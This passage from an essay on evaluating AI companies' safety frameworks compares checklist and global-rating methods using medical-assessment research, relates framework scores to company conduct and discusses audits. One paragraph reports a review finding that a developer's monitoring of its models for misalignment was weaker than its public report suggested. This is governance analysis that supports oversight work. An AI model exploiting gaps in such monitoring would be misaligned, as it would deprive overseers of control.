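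For now, assessors can sensibly use models to search every framework for passages that a human assessor missed and for exceptions that undercut a promise. A person can check each suggestion against the text in a minute or two.

### Checklists and global ratings in medicine

Medical educators have compared the two methods directly. In a clinical skills examination, trainees perform a task at each of several stations. Examiners can tick off the steps on a checklist or judge the quality of the performance on a global rating scale. Researchers can then check which scores better match a known fact, such as each trainee's years of training.

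Regehr et al. tested 53 surgery residents with one to six years of training in 1996. The residents performed simulated operations at eight stations, and two qualified surgeons marked them at each station. One surgeon completed a checklist and then a global rating, and the other gave only a global rating.

Checklist scores accounted for about 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training. Adding the same surgeons' global ratings raised this to 71%. Surgeons who had no checklist gave global ratings about as reliable and valid as those from surgeons who had completed one first, so filling in the checklist does not seem to have improved the ratings. Global ratings were also more consistent across stations, with reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.89 against 0.79 for checklists. These reliabilities measure whether residents who did well on one operation also did well on the others, not whether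 two surgeons agree.

*Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents*, a smaller study of 20 residents, supports the same conclusion. Examiners' global ratings distinguished between levels of training, but their checklists did not.

Later evidence has been more favorable to checklists. *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covers 45 studies with 1,819 trainees.

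| Measure, averaged across studies | Checklists | Global ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Consistency between items on the form | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Consistency between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Raters agreed with each other about equally well whether they used checklists or global ratings, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.76. In most studies, the two methods distinguished trainees' levels about equally well, but when one did better, it was usually the global rating. A later examination of internal medicine residents produced a similar result. Only one of its 27 stations had global ratings that rose with training while checklist scores did not.

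These averages probably overstate how similar the methods are. In 39 of the 45 studies, the same rater completed both forms, so a good or bad impression could have affected both scores. Ilgen and colleagues also note that researchers often chose trainees at very different stages of training, which makes it easier for raters to agree on who is better. Likewise, almost any two assessors would put Anthropic's safety framework above Cohere's, but that doesn't show they would agree about Microsoft's and Amazon's, which SaferAI scores equally. A reliability study should report agreement among the fuller frameworks separately.

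Some checklists also produce poor agreement between raters. *Assessing the assessment in emergency care training* covered 144 residents, 22 of whom the researchers filmed so that eight raters could assess them again. The raters' agreement was only 0.30 on whether the residents had acted correctly and 0.39 on whether they had acted in time. Even when a checklist divides a task into steps, raters must still judge whether someone has done each step properly. METR's assessors make a similar judgement when they decide whether a loosely worded sentence is a commitment.

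The findings on agreement probably carry over to safety frameworks to some extent, since they show that a checklist isn't automatically more reliable than an expert's rating. The case for global ratings carries over less well. Regehr's examiners were surgeons judging operations in their own field, whereas nobody has long experience of containing catastrophic risks from AI. Nearly all the studies in Ilgen's review concerned technical tasks, and Ilgen warns that the results may not apply to other kinds.

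Framework assessors differ most from clinical examiners in that they read promises instead of watching a performance. A trainee could describe every step of an operation correctly and still perform it badly. The medical studies therefore can't show whether a company with a good framework score will behave well.

### When the choice of scale decides the answer

The scales that medical researchers use to rate clinical trials are a closer parallel, because their assessors also work mainly from documents. In 1999, researchers applied 25 such scales to the same 17 trials, which tested whether low-molecular-weight heparin worked better than standard heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots after surgery.

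Whether the newer drug appeared better in high-quality trials depended on the scale used to rate them. With six of the scales, the high-quality trials showed no significant advantage for the newer drug, but the low-quality trials did. Seven scales gave the opposite result, and with the other twelve, the two groups of trials gave similar results. Overall quality scores were not significantly associated with the size of the drug's benefit, but one specific feature was. Trials in which the people judging the outcomes knew which drug each patient had received exaggerated the benefit by about 35% on average, although the margin of error was wide.

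The scales in that study may have varied in quality, but reliable scales can also disagree. *Evaluating the role of quality assessment of primary studies in systematic reviews* rated cancer trials using only scales with established reliability. In a review of head and neck cancer, the number of comparisons from trials rated high-quality ranged from 2 to 14, depending on the scale. Each scale could give consistent results and still measure something different from the others.

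Overall scores for safety frameworks have the same weakness, which is one reason Meta and Google DeepMind can rank in a different order from one assessment to the next. The field has no equivalent of the finding about outcome judges, because researchers have not shown that any particular feature of a framework makes a difference. To show that, they would need data on what companies did after publishing their frameworks.

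### Comparing scores with conduct

Wang and colleagues scored companies on evidence that they had kept their promises to the White House, and METR and SaferAI assessed the frameworks of eight of those companies, which allows a rough comparison. NVIDIA and Cohere had the lowest conduct scores of the eight, below OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. They also had the lowest framework scores under both methods. If conduct and framework scores were unrelated, the chance of the same two companies coming last on both would be 1 in 28.

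This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that framework scores predict conduct, because Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, before five of the eight companies had published a framework. The six leading companies also all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and most are very large. They may have more staff to write frameworks and publish evidence of good behaviour, which would raise both scores.

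The results for individual promises are less consistent. Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere scored zero for evidence that they protected their model weights, yet METR later found a commitment to weight security in all three companies' frameworks. The companies may have improved their security in the meantime or disclosed too little before, and METR's marks are not enough to determine which.

The clearest reported breach of a framework is xAI's. Stelling and colleagues write that the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's test results, although it had committed in its framework to share such results. Anyone could see on the day of release that the card was missing.

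When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, its framework was still a draft, and it did not publish the final version until August. xAI could argue that the draft did not bind it. That would be a poor excuse, since xAI had published the draft in response to its Seoul commitment and had no other framework in force, but it shows why assessors should record the status and date of every promise.

Neither method would have detected the breach. METR has no element for publishing test results, and SaferAI takes each commitment at face value, so it could have given xAI credit for the promise both before and after xAI broke it. Both assessors gave xAI a low score, which is consistent with the idea that companies with weak frameworks also follow them less closely. One case can't establish that, especially since nobody has searched equally hard for broken promises at all twelve companies.

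### What confidential access adds

Many of the most important promises concern events inside a company that outsiders can learn about only if the company gives them access. For example, for its October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's Risk Report, METR could examine material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm.

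METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but METR attributed that level mainly to the models' still-limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. The withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A grader working from the public report could therefore have been right about the overall risk but given Anthropic too much credit for its monitoring, an error that would matter more as the models became more capable.

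With this kind of access, an assessor using an element checklist can check whether each element is carried out in practice as well as promised in the framework. For example, they can find out whether promised monitoring is running and which models it covers. For a graded rubric, access provides evidence about quality that the text can't supply, such as how often the monitoring misses something it should have caught. This evidence could change the GovAI rubric's grades for credibility and compliance even if the framework's wording stayed the same.

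Confidential evidence could raise or lower a company's grade. Companies may withhold material because it would help attackers, and some of it may show that their safeguards work well. But companies also choose what to publish, so unflattering evidence is more likely to be withheld.

Access to confidential evidence also makes an assessment harder to check. Readers can compare METR's checklist marks with the quotations beside them, but they can't re-examine examples that Anthropic has kept confidential. One solution is for two reviewers to grade the same material separately before they discuss it. They could then publish both sets of grades and a measure of agreement without disclosing the evidence.

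More companies may soon have to give outsiders access to their internal files. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that, according to the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so auditors who start on time may work for the first month without an agreed standard.

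Auditors' usefulness to people assessing frameworks will depend on what they examine. If they look only at whether a company has the right committees and written procedures, they will produce something like a checklist with better evidence. To test adherence, they would need to choose particular decisions and trace each one through the records. For the release of a new model, they would check whether the company finished the evaluations beforehand, who approved the release, and whether the safeguards had passed their tests by then. Auditors should also choose the decisions themselves, since a company would offer its best examples.

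A company may want to keep unfavorable audit findings private, because California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. At a minimum, auditors could publish how many commitments came due during the year and how many of those the company kept, broke or could not document.

Readers would need all of those numbers, because a simple percentage would favour companies that promise very little. If one company kept 18 of the 20 firm commitments that had come due and another kept both of its two, the second would score higher (100% against 90%) even though the first had kept nine times as many.
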